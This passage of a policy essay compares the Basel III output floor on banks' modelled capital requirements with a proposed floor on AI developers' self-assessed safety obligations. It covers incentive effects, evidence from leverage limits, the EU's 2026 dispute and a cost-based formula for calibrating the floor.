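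Negotiators nevertheless spent much of their energy on the percentage. Before the agreement of December 2017, the Europeans, especially the French, rejected any floor above 70%, while a group led by the United States wanted 75% or 80%. A commentary from that period, *Focus on Basel output floor calibration misses the point*, argued that "the floor has little meaning" until everyone knew the final standardised approaches. The arithmetic supports this, since cutting the percentage from 80% to 70% lowers the floor by 12.5%, while cutting the weight in the example from 100% to 65% lowers it by 35%.

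Banks had made a similar complaint when the Committee first consulted on the floor. *Too many questions in Basel floor plans, industry claims* reported that banks felt they could not judge the plans while the standardised rules were under revision. The BBA wanted the Committee to finish the standardised approaches and run a dedicated impact study before introducing a floor, and called this sequence "vital". The four associations added in their joint letter that a higher standardised figure was not necessarily the true one.

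Banks were right that the percentage depends on the table, though they also stood to gain from delay. The Basel Committee had planned from the start to consider them together, and the Basel Committee (2017) announced the 72.5% floor on the same day it published the final text of the other reforms.

However, the Committee accepted an imperfect default. According to BBVA Research (2017), part of a Spanish bank, the Committee had failed after nearly three years to agree on any change to the treatment of loans to governments, and it went ahead without one. An AI regulator could also postpone a disputed part of the default, as long as the parts that matter most for the floor were sound.

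### AI defaults are young and keep moving

No AI default has had this kind of preparation. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, listed the current safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All were less than eight months old, with dates ranging from 15 April to 22 September 2025. Anthropic has replaced its framework several times since.

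These frameworks would be a poor reference even if they were stable, because a developer could lower its own floor by rewriting its framework. The EU Code is a better reference. In July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code's safety chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

But many of the Code's duties refer to the "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice. These duties become stricter as methods improve, without anyone having to amend the text. However, the wording also makes a ratio meaningless, because nobody can say whether 72.5% of state-of-the-art testing means fewer tests, fewer days or last year's methods.

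A tier limit would fit the wording better. The Code defines best practice separately from the state of the art, as the methods that developers of these models accept as the best at a given time. A regulator could let a favourable self-assessment lower a duty from the state of the art to best practice, but no further. But the industry decides what counts as best practice, so the floor would fall if all the main developers cut back on testing.

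To set the floor as a ratio, someone has to turn the general wording into numbers. The regulator could publish a dated schedule that lists the required tests, the days of testing for each risk and the access that testers must have, and replace it at fixed intervals. The duty to use state-of-the-art methods would still cover dangers that the schedule missed. Developers would know what they had to do and when each schedule would expire.

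The list of tests would probably need revising at least once a year. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter suggested regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. That may be often enough for the Code's general principles, but a developer with one major release every 110 days, the rate Gomez and colleagues cite, would release six or seven models between reviews. The Code already requires developers to reassess their own frameworks at least every 12 months.

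A regulator needs staff to revise the schedule frequently. The same drafters worried that nobody in the EU's AI Office was responsible for tracking frontier AI development and working out what it meant for the rules. They wanted a unit for this and supported expanding the AI safety team to 100 people. A regulator that cannot keep the schedule up to date should probably not attach a ratio to it.

It also matters which models the default applies to. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The drafters wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies at the frontier, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass this threshold within a few years. Many of those models will be well behind the frontier, and their developers will have good reasons to argue for reduced obligations. A floor would still hold them to most of the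 obligations designed for the most capable models. Regulators would have to raise the threshold, or tie it to what models can do, before introducing a floor.

Some floors could be introduced sooner because they need little measurement. A duty to report serious incidents does not require points or levels, and it remains useful even if the rest of the default is badly designed. A regulator would also learn from the reports which defaults were too weak, and it would need that evidence before it could defend a figure such as 40 days.

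## What a binding floor does to behaviour

Once a bank or an AI developer has reached the floor, an even lower estimate of risk does not reduce its obligations any further. The firm therefore has less reason to understate its risk, but it also gets no further reduction for making its loans or its model safer.

### The reward for a low estimate

Suppose all of a bank's loans are €200,000 home loans with a standardised risk weight of 30%, and its honest estimate of the weight is 25%. Each percentage point it takes off its estimate saves €160 of capital per loan. Without a floor, reporting 10% would save €2,400. With the output floor at 21.75%, reporting 10% saves only €520. A bank whose honest estimate is 12% gains nothing by reporting 8%, because both are below the floor. Its estimate therefore probably becomes more trustworthy, even though it no longer affects the requirement.

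In *Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction*, Blum (2008) showed that when supervisors have limited power to identify or punish dishonest banks, banks may report their risk truthfully only if they also face a minimum capital requirement that doesn't depend on their reports. Shareholders can gain from hidden risk because, if the bank fails, others bear any losses beyond what the shareholders put in. The minimum reduces this gain by putting more of the shareholders' own money at stake. It also leaves more capital for a supervisor to take if it catches the bank lying.

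A simplified version of the argument, which is not Blum's own model, shows how the two effects combine. Honesty pays when:

g × (H − m) ≤ p × m

Suppose that for every €100 of loans, a bank would owe €8 of capital if it reported honestly and €2 if it lied. The bank gains 10 cents a year for each euro of capital it avoids, and each year there is a 5% chance that the supervisor catches the lie and takes all the bank's capital. Without a minimum, lying saves €0.60 a year and costs €0.10 in expected penalties. A minimum of €6 reduces the saving to €0.20 and raises the expected penalty to €0.30, so the bank does better by telling the truth.

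The lowest minimum that achieves this is about €5.33. If the supervisor caught 20% of dishonest banks, €2.67 would be enough. *Optimal Bank Capital Requirements* (Berardi and Marcelletti, 2017) describes the same relationship in Blum's model, where weaker supervisors need a higher leverage ratio. The paper's own model favours risk-based requirements backed by fines, with no leverage ratio, but it imposes truthful reporting from the start.

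Blum's minimum does not vary with risk, while the output floor is based on the standardised risk weights. The argument should still apply, because a bank can't use its own model to lower either minimum.

This argument applies to AI only in part. A floor reduces what a developer gains from a low estimate, but a regulator cannot confiscate 600 hours of completed testing. Outside testing, however, raises the chance of catching what the developer left out. A floor on outside testing would therefore probably encourage honesty more than a floor on days of staged release.

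*Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2015) is much less favourable to floors. In its theoretical model, each bank knows which risk model is right but can report a more optimistic one at some cost. When there is only one bank, a floor never makes reporting worse. A very safe bank reports truthfully because it has to hold the minimum anyway, though that is more capital than it needs. A somewhat riskier bank understates its risk just enough to bring its capital requirement down to the floor. A very risky bank finds that too costly, so it understates its risk as much as it would without a floor.

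When there are many banks, the minimum can make some of them less honest. Safe banks have to lend less, so interest rates rise, from 8.5% to 10.3% in one numerical example. Higher rates make lending more profitable, which gives riskier banks a stronger reason to understate their risk and lend more. Something similar could happen in AI if a floor delayed the safest models. Developers of riskier models would face less competition and might gain more from an optimistic assessment that let them release early. With so few developers, it is hard to say how large this effect would be.

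Colliard says the framework also applies to others who choose their own risk models, such as credit rating agencies and traders whose pay depends on risk estimates. AI developers seem to be in much the same position.

### Two loans with the same standard weight

The main cost of a binding floor appears when a bank chooses between two borrowers. Both want €200,000 to buy a home, and both loans have a standardised weight of 30%, but the bank's model correctly rates one as safer:

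| | Safer loan | Riskier loan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modelled weight | 10% | 20% |
| Capital without a floor | €1,600 | €3,200 |
| Weight under a binding floor (0.725 × 30%) | 21.75% | 21.75% |
| Capital under a binding floor | €3,480 | €3,480 |

Suppose each euro of capital costs the bank 10 cents a year more than a euro of deposits. Without the floor, the safer loan costs the bank €160 a year less to fund than the riskier one, or 0.08% of the loan. The bank will therefore prefer the riskier borrower only if that loan earns at least 0.08 percentage points more after expected losses, whereas under the floor any extra return is enough. On €50 billion of lending, the 0.08% saving comes to €40 million a year.

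The bank can't add risk indefinitely. Riskier loans raise its modelled total, and once that total passes 72.5% of the standardised total, the model determines its capital requirement again.

A binding floor can also make safer lending more expensive for a bank and riskier lending cheaper. Acosta-Smith and colleagues use UK data in which mortgages have an average modelled weight of 16% and a standardised weight of 30%, while loans to companies have weights of 57% and 70%. When the floor binds, another £1 million of mortgages adds £217,500 to RWAs instead of £160,000, an increase of 36%. Another £1 million of company loans adds £507,500 instead of £570,000, a decrease of 11%.

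These figures also explain why the floor affects low-risk mortgage lenders most. A bank with only average UK mortgages has modelled RWAs equal to 53% of its standardised RWAs, so the floor raises its RWAs by more than a third. For a bank with only average company loans, the figure is 81%, so the floor does not bind. A mortgage bank with unusually careful borrowers is further below the floor than its competitors, and if it only lends mortgages, it has no unmodelled business to make up the difference. Copenhagen Economics' *Final Basel III and the Danish mortgage sector* (2022), a consultancy study, forecast that the floor would bind Denmark's mortgage banks and raise their requirements significantly under the EU's original proposal.

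A binding floor can even require banks to hold more capital against loans to some safe companies than against loans to riskier ones. Copenhagen Economics' *EU implementation of the final Basel III* (2021) points out that a loan to a large international company with no credit rating and no default in decades could require more capital than a loan to a newly opened web shop. The EU's temporary relief for unrated companies makes this less likely.

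Banks seem to respond to the incentive that a binding floor removes. *When do banks react to anticipated capital reliefs*, a paper published by the Bank of England, used data on all mortgage transactions to study banks that expected lower capital requirements. After the policy was published, those banks moved permanently into low-risk assets, which increased their capital relief. Under a binding floor, the same move would have brought them much less relief.

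A shift away from mortgages is not necessarily bad for the economy. In the model built by Acosta-Smith and colleagues, the floor slows mortgage lending during a boom and speeds up lending to companies, which spend the money on investment. After shocks to productivity, risk-weighted assets vary about 20% less than they would without the floor and the ratio of credit to GDP varies about 12% less, but GDP varies more. The model treats the banking system as a whole, so it can't show what happens to a specialist lender that is always at the floor.

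### How banks responded to leverage limits

There is little direct evidence on how banks respond to the output floor because it is so new. The best evidence comes from leverage limits, which are set without regard to risk. Leverage limits should distort banks' choices more than the output floor does, because the floor still requires more than twice as much capital for the average UK company loan as for a mortgage.

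Sweden's financial supervisor warned in 2015 that a binding leverage ratio or standardised floor could produce "a smaller, but riskier banking system". *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability* (Acosta Smith, Grill and Lang, 2017), a study of 655 EU banks from 2005 to 2014, quotes the warning. The supervisor had good reason to worry, since Swedish banks' risk-weighted assets averaged only 28% of total assets, compared with 50% for the whole sample.

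The study compared banks below the planned 3% leverage ratio with banks above it, before and after the Basel Committee announced the plan at the end of 2009. Banks below 3% raised their risk-weighted assets as a share of total assets by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points more than they otherwise would have. But they also raised capital, which had a much larger effect on their risk of distress. In simulations based on 252 cases of bank distress, that risk fell even when the increase in risk-taking was assumed to be three times as large as estimated.

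RWAs are an imperfect measure of risk-taking because many banks calculate them with their own models. If Blum is right, a leverage limit makes banks report risk more honestly, which would raise RWAs even if the banks bought nothing riskier. Some of the increase could therefore come from better reporting.

*Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage* (Choi, Holcomb and Morgan, 2018) avoids this problem by using the yields on banks' securities, which do not depend on the banks' models. It compares the 15 US banks covered by a new leverage rule with the next 18 largest, using confidential filings on more than 75,000 securities. After regulators settled the details of the rule in 2014, yields at the covered banks rose by about 0.4 percentage points relative to the others. The covered banks bought riskier securities and held fewer safe ones, starting more than three years before the rule took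 effect.

The banks did not shift towards riskier loans, and their overall risk did not clearly rise. Those that the rule constrained most had increased their capital, which seems to have offset the riskier securities. But the banks didn't become clearly safer either, which is disappointing for a rule that made them hold more capital.

A floor can also make banks more alike. *Leverage ratio requirement, credit allocation and bank stability* (Kiema and Jokivuolle, 2011) uses a theoretical model to show that a 3% leverage ratio would barely change interest rates or total lending. Banks that had specialised in low-risk loans would add high-risk ones, and other banks would take over some of the low-risk lending. More banks would then hold low-risk loans, so more could fail if everyone had badly underestimated the danger of those loans. A much higher ratio would probably improve stability, because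 each bank could survive larger losses.

The evidence suggests that banks take moderately more risk under such limits, but that the extra capital they hold makes up for it. AI developers have no equivalent to that capital, because extra testing helps only if it reveals a danger and the developer fixes it. Side effects that seem tolerable in banking might therefore be more serious in AI, even if developers respond no more strongly than banks did.

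### A developer at the floor

In the earlier AI example, the default was 1,000 hours of testing and the floor was 60%. Suppose a developer's model justifies 400 hours, and filtering dangerous material out of its training data would reduce this to 200. Without a floor, filtering would save 200 hours of testing. With the floor, the developer owes 600 hours either way, so the rule gives it no reason to filter. It may still do so because it fears lawsuits, wants a good reputation or cares about safety.

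For an AI developer, the equivalent of buying higher-yielding securities would be releasing a more capable model. Suppose one version of a model justifies 500 hours of testing and a less capable version justifies 200. If the floor is 600 hours, the developer owes 600 for either version, so it will probably choose the one that earns more.

A floor weakens the incentive for safety work only in comparison with a rule that gives full relief. If the default were fixed at 1,000 hours for everyone, developers would get no regulatory reward for safety work. A 60% floor still rewards a developer that makes its model safe enough to go from 900 hours to 700. The incentive is weak only for developers that have already reached the floor, some of which will have reached it by making their models unusually safe.

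A floor also reduces the incentive to spend money on assessment. In *Basel isn’t trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone*, an opinion piece about an earlier plan for banks, GlobalCapital asked why a bank would maintain advanced models if they hardly reduced the capital it had to hold. Lower spending could do more harm in AI, where assessment methods are immature and developers do much of the work to improve them. A developer that needs only enough evidence to reach 600 hours may stop there and miss a new danger that a better test might have revealed.

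But developers may be more candid in the assessments they do carry out. Suppose an employee finds a problem that raises the estimate from 200 hours to 500. Without a floor, reporting the problem adds 300 hours to the testing the company must do. With the 600-hour floor, the company must do 600 hours either way, so managers have less reason to argue with the finding. The floor no longer has this effect once the honest estimate exceeds 600 hours, and regulators most need to hear about findings that push the estimate that high.

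If Colliard is right, developers with honest figures somewhat above 600 will tend to report about 600. In a large industry, a regulator could look for a cluster of assessments at the floor, but with five or ten frontier developers, a cluster would be very hard to distinguish from chance.

Similarity is a concern in AI too, because developers may all miss the same danger if a floor makes them spend most of their testing budgets on the same required tests. A regulator could reduce this problem by reserving some of the required hours for tests that the outside experts choose.

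### Ways to keep the incentive for safety

A regulator could lower the default itself when independent testers confirm that a safeguard works. If verified data filtering reduced the default from 1,000 hours to 700, the floor would fall from 600 to 420, so even a developer at the floor would save 180 hours by filtering. Basel's standardised table already does this for home loans. A loan of no more than half the property's value gets a weight of 20%, so under a binding floor it adds 14.5% instead of 21.75%, and a bank at the floor still has a reason to ask for larger deposits.

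This approach rewards only safeguards that the regulator has listed and that someone can verify. It would not help the two borrowers above, who differ in ways the table ignores. Developers might choose a listed safeguard over a newer one that works better. If the regulator accepted the developer's own evidence that a safeguard worked, self-assessment would lower the floor that was supposed to limit it.

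Developers could also keep publishing the results of their self-assessments from before the floor was applied. A developer that justified 200 hours could then show customers and insurers that it had done better than one that justified 500, even though both owed 600. Banks already publish a similar comparison.

An AI developer's claims are harder to check than a bank's, and customers may care more about what a model can do than about harm to strangers. Publishing the developer's estimate can also undo part of the gain in honesty from the floor. If a low published estimate wins contracts, a developer at the floor again has a reason to understate its estimate, and the floor doesn't limit that reward. Publication would work better if an outside reviewer checked the estimate first.

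Another reply is to set the floor so low that it binds only on outliers, so that most firms would keep the full reward for reducing risk. Copenhagen Economics' *Impact of final Basel III in Denmark*, a study on the website of the Danish banking association, made a similar case for a design called parallel stacks. Like the separate requirement the BBA had wanted, this design would leave reported RWAs unchanged, but its floor would count only the capital rules from the original Basel III package, not later additions.

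For example, suppose the original package requires capital of 10.5% of RWAs and later rules add 4.5 percentage points. A bank has modelled RWAs of 55 and standardised RWAs of 100. The usual calculation gives 15% of 55, or 8.25, and the separate floor gives 10.5% of 72.5, or about 7.6, so the floor does not bind. It would bind only if modelled RWAs fell below about 51, which makes the effective floor about 51% of standardised RWAs rather than the headline 72.5%.

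A low floor still allows most understatement. If the floor were 30% of a 1,000-hour AI default, a developer whose model needs 900 hours of testing could argue for as few as 300. If all developers underestimated their models by a similar amount, none would be an outlier. The outliers that the floor did affect would include the safest developers as well as the most careless, so the companies with the best safety work would still face the incentive problem.

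When penalties are not available, Colliard prefers to make requirements less sensitive to the firm's report across the whole range. In the AI example, a regulator could give developers credit for half of any reduction they justified. A developer that justified 400 hours would owe 700, and one that justified 200 would owe 600. Filtering the training data would then save 100 hours, whereas under the 60% floor it would save none.

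Half credit also halves the reward for small understatements, but it rewards large ones that a floor would not. A developer with an honest figure of 600 hours would save 200 hours by claiming 200, whereas under the 60% floor it would save nothing. In Colliard's model, flatter requirements keep banks honest by reducing the reward for misreporting below what banks lose by it. An AI developer would face such a loss only if auditors, whistleblowers or its own staff caught the false estimate. If they rarely did, the regulator would have to reduce the credit further, which would also reduce the reward for making models safer.

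## Where to set the floor

A floor's percentage affects both how much it protects and how much it burdens careful firms. Regulators reached Basel's 72.5% by negotiation, and the figure has little to do with how wrong risk estimates tend to be, so it may be a poor starting point for AI even though it seems a natural one.

### How regulators arrived at 72.5%

In a 2016 consultation, the Basel Committee suggested a wide range for the floor, from 60% to 90%. The bank in Basel's worked example has risk-weighted assets (RWAs) of 76 under its approved approaches and 140 under the standardised ones. A 60% floor would add 8 to its RWAs, and a 90% floor would add 50.

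By late 2017 the dispute was mainly between the French limit of 70% and the American-led group's minimum of 75%. The final figure, 72.5%, is halfway between them. Stefan Ingves, who chaired the Committee, said it was a compromise that not every member thought was correct, but still "a very good number", according to American Banker's *Global regulators agree on capital ‘floor’ for remaining Basel rules* (2017).

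The deal also depended on other rules. Shortly before the agreement, *Basel heading for ‘rotten’ compromise, warns EU lawmaker* described a US commitment to new rules on trading risk as essential for getting Europe to accept 72.5%. At the start of December 2026, the US had still not finalised its version of those rules.

Analysis did play a part. The Committee's impact studies could estimate how much capital each candidate floor would add, and Mario Draghi, who chaired the body that oversees the Committee, said the aim was to reduce unjustified differences between banks without significantly raising capital overall. That aim probably ruled out the top of the range, but it could hardly decide between 70% and 75%. It also limited the cost to banks, whereas to derive the floor from the errors in banks' models, the Committee would have needed to know how much capital banks really needed as a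 share of the standardised figure, and how often that share was far above what their models produced.

### The phase-in and the EU's reliefs

Basel's original timetable started the floor at 50% in 2022 and raised it each year until it reached 72.5% in 2027. The pandemic delayed both dates by a year, and the EU started two years later still. During the phase-in, national authorities may also stop the floor from raising a bank's RWAs by more than 25%. The example bank would go through the EU's steps like this if its authority used the cap:

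| Year | Floor | Floor in RWAs | RWAs the bank counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 50% | 70 | 76 |
| 2026 | 55% | 77 | 77 |
| 2027 | 60% | 84 | 84 |
| 2028 | 65% | 91 | 91 |
| 2029 | 70% | 98 | 95 (capped) |
| 2030 | 72.5% | 101.5 | 101.5 |

A phase-in gives banks time to build up capital from profits instead of cutting their lending. It also makes the first two years a poor guide to the finished rule. Even for this bank, which gains far more from its models than most, the floor adds nothing in 2025 and only 1 in 2026.

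Some of the EU's reliefs will outlast the phase-in. Until the end of 2032, a bank can give certain companies without a credit rating a weight of 65% in the floor calculation instead of 100%, which lowers the floor for those loans to about 47% of the normal standardised figure. Arnal and Lannoo point out that the law allows an extension of up to four years after an evaluation by the European Banking Authority (EBA), so some reliefs could last until the end of 2036.

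The relief for unrated companies also makes the floor depend partly on banks' own estimates, the same estimates that the floor is meant to limit. A bank can use the 65% weight only if it estimates the company's chance of default at 0.5% or less, so an estimate of 0.51% requires much more capital than one of 0.50%. In the German study by Behn and colleagues, estimates were 22–29% lower where a low figure saved capital. A bias of that size would bring an honest estimate of 0.6% below the threshold.

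### Europe's dispute in 2026

Banks have a lot to gain from weakening the floor. The full rule would add about €500 billion to EU banks' risk-weighted assets by 2033, or 8% on average, according to *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (Walker, 2025). At the 8% minimum capital ratio, banks would need another €40 billion of capital.

In February 2026, the European Commission opened a consultation on the competitiveness of EU banks. It asked whether to make the reliefs permanent, whether to apply the floor only to whole banking groups, and whether to raise the 72.5% level, lower it or make it more sensitive to risk.

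Much of the lobbying was about the rules behind the headline percentage. According to Arnal and Lannoo, the European Banking Federation cared more about longer reliefs and a more risk-sensitive calculation than about a lower percentage. The French banks' association (FBF, 2026) asked the EU to make the reliefs permanent and freeze the floor at its 2026 level of 55%. The example bank would then permanently count 77 instead of 101.5.

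BusinessEurope (2026), a lobby group for companies, wanted the EU to recalibrate the standardised approach itself, including the weights for property loans and unrated companies. This would treat banks more equally, since those without internal models would benefit too. But it would also hide the reduction, because once the special weights became the normal ones, people could no longer compare the floor with and without them.

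EBA (2026) found no evidence that the post-crisis rules had hurt banks' lending or raised their cost of capital, even though the main argument for relief is that capital requirements hold back lending. It concluded that banks had met the demand for credit overall. Loans to companies grew by about 1.8% in the year to June 2025, and loans to households by 2.9%. A Commission staff document, *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026), reports that banks turned down loan requests from 1% of firms in 2025, compared with 3% the year before. The most common reason firms gave for not applying was that they had enough money of their own.

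These figures make it hard to argue that the floor was already leaving companies short of credit. But the floor was only 50% in 2025, so the figures can't show the effect of a 72.5% floor. The Commission staff document also contains some evidence for the banks' side. Banks' share of corporate debt has fallen significantly since the financial crisis, which the document attributes to stricter requirements that forced banks to shrink.

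*French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor* (Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands were resisting the French push for capital relief. Alexander reported that the French supervisor's deputy cites the repairs already made to banks' models as a reason for relief. But France also wanted a lower floor in 2017, before most of those repairs, so it probably has other reasons too.

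Arnal and Lannoo make the fullest case for keeping 72.5%. They argue that a lower floor would make banks' capital ratios less comparable, and that the EU would lose its standing to demand that other countries follow the Basel rules. Another round of changes would also create the uncertainty that simplification is supposed to remove. If supervisors require extra capital for a model weakness that the floor already covers, Arnal and Lannoo would correct that overlap without changing the floor.

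They also note that few banks would be short of capital under the full rules. This is compatible with Walker's €500 billion because most banks hold more capital than they need. EU banks' ratio of highest-quality capital to RWAs averaged 15.8% at the end of 2024, according to Agence Europe's *European Banking Authority sets out its priorities for strengthening competitiveness*. An 8% rise in RWAs would lower that to about 14.6%.

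Their example of Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, is weaker. Dexia passed an EU stress test in July 2011 and needed a rescue within months, but its problems came largely from short-term funding and government bonds, and a floor on modelled risk weights would have done little about either. More importantly, their arguments support having a stable and credible floor but don't show that the 72.5% Basel chose is better than 70% or 75%.

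The EU has not yet decided. In June, European banking regulators rejected the industry's calls for major changes to capital requirements, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Sector Unhappy With EU Updates to Capital Regulations* (2026). In July, the European Commission promised "clear proposals" on the floor and on the reliefs for unrated companies and mortgages in *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026), but it named no new percentage. The Commission wants to preserve banks' resilience but move away from what it calls an often highly risk-averse approach, and it accepts that some of its measures will affect capital requirements. It plans to publish the legislation in the first quarter of 2027, according to its *Strengthening the EU banking sector* (2026).

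The EBA's position could still change. In April it wanted banks' capital to stay at its current level. Wilkes (2026) reported in *EBA brainstorming ways to make capital rules competitive* that by November the EBA was working on ways to make the rules more competitive and hoped to give its advice by year-end.

### A formula for an AI floor

An AI regulator could start with the two ways a floor can be wrong. A floor set too low leaves a dangerous model with too little protection, and one set too high requires too much for a safe model. Shops face a similar problem when they order newspapers, because ordering too few loses sales and ordering too many leaves waste. The standard solution to the newspaper problem also works for a floor. The following illustration uses invented numbers.

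Measure everything as a share of the default obligation:

- N is the share that a model truly needs.
- a is the share that its developer claims is enough.
- f is the floor.
- u is the cost to society of each unit of protection that is missing.
- o is the cost of each unit that is unnecessary.

When a is below f, the developer owes f. Now raise the floor by one small unit. For every model that needs more than f, this avoids a cost of u. For every model that needs f or less, it wastes o. Raising the floor is worthwhile as long as the total avoided is larger than the total wasted, and the two balance when:

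P(N ≤ f, given that a is below f) = u / (u + o)

The left side is the proportion of claims below the floor for which the floor provides enough protection. Claims above the floor don't count because it doesn't change what those developers owe. If missing protection is three times as bad as unnecessary protection, the right side is 3/4, so the floor should provide enough protection for three-quarters of the models it affects.

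Suppose 100 developers each claim that their model needs only 30% of the default. In fact 60 models need 30%, 25 need 50%, 10 need 70% and 5 need all of it. A floor of 50% is enough for 85 of the models, and a floor of 70% is enough for 95. The table adds up the percentage points of missing and unnecessary protection across all 100 models. The last three columns give the total cost, with each unnecessary point costing 1 and each missing point costing 3, 9 or 99:

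| Floor | Missing points | Unnecessary points | Cost at 3 to 1 | Cost at 9 to 1 | Cost at 99 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 1,250 | 0 | 3,750 | 11,250 | 123,750 |
| 50% | 450 | 1,200 | **2,550** | 5,250 | 45,750 |
| 70% | 150 | 2,900 | 3,350 | **4,250** | 17,750 |
| 100% | 0 | 5,750 | 5,750 | 5,750 | **5,750** |

The best floor is 50% of the default obligations at a cost ratio of 3 to 1, 70% at 9 to 1 and 100% at 99 to 1. Most of the developers are honest in all three cases. At 99 to 1, the five dangerous models justify applying the full default to the other 95 as well.

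The formula may be most useful for working backwards from a proposed floor to the assumptions behind it. In this example, 50% is the right floor only if missing protection is between 1.5 and about 5.7 times as bad as unnecessary protection. Someone who proposes 50% must believe that the ratio is in that range, or that fewer low claims are wrong than the example assumes. Other people can then challenge either belief. Nobody in the Basel negotiations had to state such specific beliefs to ask for 70% or 75%.

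### When the harm could be catastrophic

Very high stakes push the answer towards no relief at all. In the example this happens once the ratio passes 19 to 1. In general, the floor should be 100% when the proportion of low claims that conceal a model needing the full default is larger than:

o / (u + o)

Refusing all relief can be justified without extreme assumptions. Suppose each percentage point of the default costs €100,000, and each point that is needed but waived adds a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster that costs €100 billion. Waiving a needed point then costs €10 million on average, 100 times as much as requiring an unnecessary one. With these numbers, the regulator should refuse all relief unless fewer than about one in 100 low claims is for a model that needs the full default.

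To be 95% confident of that, the regulator would have to check roughly 300 low claims and find no such model among them. Gomez and colleagues cite a rate of one major model every 110 days per developer. At that rate, five developers would release about 17 models a year, and collecting 300 low claims would take 18 years even if every model came with one.

Self-assessment would still have a use under a floor of 100%, because a developer's findings could add to its obligations. But there are good reasons not to apply 100% to everything. Expert testers are scarce, and if 17 models a year need 1,000 hours each while the experts have only 10,000 hours, somebody has to decide which models get less. Testing a harmless model may then take hours away from a dangerous one, which makes o much larger than the testers' fees. Delays also keep models from people who would benefit from them.

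The cost ratio also differs between duties. The harm from a stolen model that can help design pathogens has no obvious limit, so the formula supports little or no relief from security duties for such a model. The harm from a staged release of a coding assistant that is slightly too short is much smaller. A regulator could reasonably set a floor of 100% for security in the first case and 50% for staged release in the second.

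No floor is high enough for a model that needs more than the whole default.

### Uneven costs and changing claims

In the example, every missing point does the same amount of harm, which is unlikely. Suppose instead that harm rises with the square of the shortfall, so a 40-point gap is four times as bad as a 20-point gap. If a 20-point gap does as much harm as it did at 3 to 1, the best floor rises from 50% to about 61%. The few models with very large gaps now account for most of the harm, so it is worth reducing those gaps even if the higher floor suits the other models less well.

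Protection can also increase in steps. A series of tests might reveal a dangerous ability only when testers reach a particular technique, and stopping just before it could be as bad as stopping at the start. If all the models in the example were like this, a 60% floor would impose a greater burden than a 50% floor without protecting any more models. The burden of unnecessary protection may also be uneven. If the last few hundred hours require the rarest experts, the best floor is lower than the simple formula suggests.

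Developers will also change their claims once a floor exists, which can raise or lower the best floor. For example, at a cost ratio of 30 to 1, the best floor for the original 100 claims is 100% of the default, which allows no relief. But with a 70% floor, a developer who falsely claims its model needs only 30% of the default saves 30 points instead of 70. If this leads three of the five developers whose models need the full default to admit it, a 70% floor becomes better than allowing no relief.

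On the other hand, developers may treat the floor as the regulator's opinion of what is normally enough. Suppose 20 more developers have models that need 80%. They used to claim 80%, but now they claim 30% and rely on the floor to set a respectable minimum. At 3 to 1, the best floor then rises from 50% to 70%. The regulator therefore can't set the floor permanently from claims made before it existed.

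### Finding out what models need

Nobody can observe N directly, but a regulator could estimate it, most simply by having several teams assess the same model, much as the Basel Committee had many banks rate the same borrowers. Before seeing the developer's claim, each team would estimate how much of the default the model needs. If the developer says 30% and four teams say 45%, 50%, 50% and 80%, the developer's claim is probably too low, and the regulator should find out why one team said 80%. The weakness of this method is that all the teams may miss the same danger.

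A better method for testing duties is to run the full default on a random sample of models whose developers claimed they needed less, and record when testers first find each serious problem. If the last one appears after 480 of 1,000 hours, the model needed at least 48% of the default. The sample has to be random because a regulator that picked only suspicious models would overestimate how often developers are wrong. The order of the tests should be random too, since otherwise the result depends partly on which tests came first.

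A year after release, the regulator could also compare each claim with what users, attackers and outside researchers had discovered. A developer whose last three claims all proved too low might face a higher floor next time, much as Basel's market-risk rules raise the multiplier for banks whose risk models keep failing. But popular models attract more scrutiny, so their problems are more likely to come to light. And if a developer did 600 hours of testing and fixed what it found, a year without incidents would not show that 300 hours would have been enough.

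Even good data would leave a wide range of defensible floors. Suppose the regulator fully tests 20 models with low claims and finds that one needed the whole default. Its best estimate of the share that need it is 5%, but the true share could plausibly be from about 0.1% to 25%. At the top of that range, allowing no relief is right once missing protection is three times as bad as unnecessary protection. At the bottom, the ratio would have to be several hundred to one. The floor would therefore still depend heavily on judgement and bargaining, as it did in Basel, though the data could rule out some positions.

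### Starting high or starting low

The Basel standard set a low initial floor and scheduled increases, but such a schedule can stall. Canada stopped at 67.5%, and French banks want the EU to stop at 55%. Each increase imposes a visible new cost on a few well-organised firms, while the people the floor protects mostly don't know it exists. AI developers would have the same reasons to ask for a freeze, and a strong argument for one if a rival country had no floor.

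The best reason for phasing in Basel's floor gradually applies less to AI. Banks held decades-long mortgages made under the old rules and needed time to find capital for them. A developer deciding whether to release a new model has no comparable earlier commitments. The main constraint is the number of qualified testers, so a regulator could first apply a high floor to the few most capable models, then add others as more testers become available.

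Starting with a high floor also produces better evidence. If every developer has to do 1,000 hours of testing, the regulator soon learns how often the last 400 reveal anything. If the floor is 300 hours, many developers will stop there, and the regulator may not learn what the other 700 would have revealed until something goes wrong.

However, starting with a high floor raises the total cost if the stakes turn out to be modest. In the example, a regulator that sets the floor at 100% when the true ratio is 9 to 1 adds 1,500 to the total cost compared with the best floor. One that sets it at 50% when the true ratio is 99 to 1 adds 40,000. A regulator that can't tell which ratio is right should clearly start at 100%. But if the realistic range is between 3 to 1 and 9 to 1, 100% is the worst of the three higher floors at both ends of that range, and 70% is a safer start. An unnecessarily harsh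 rule might also lose political support and disappear.

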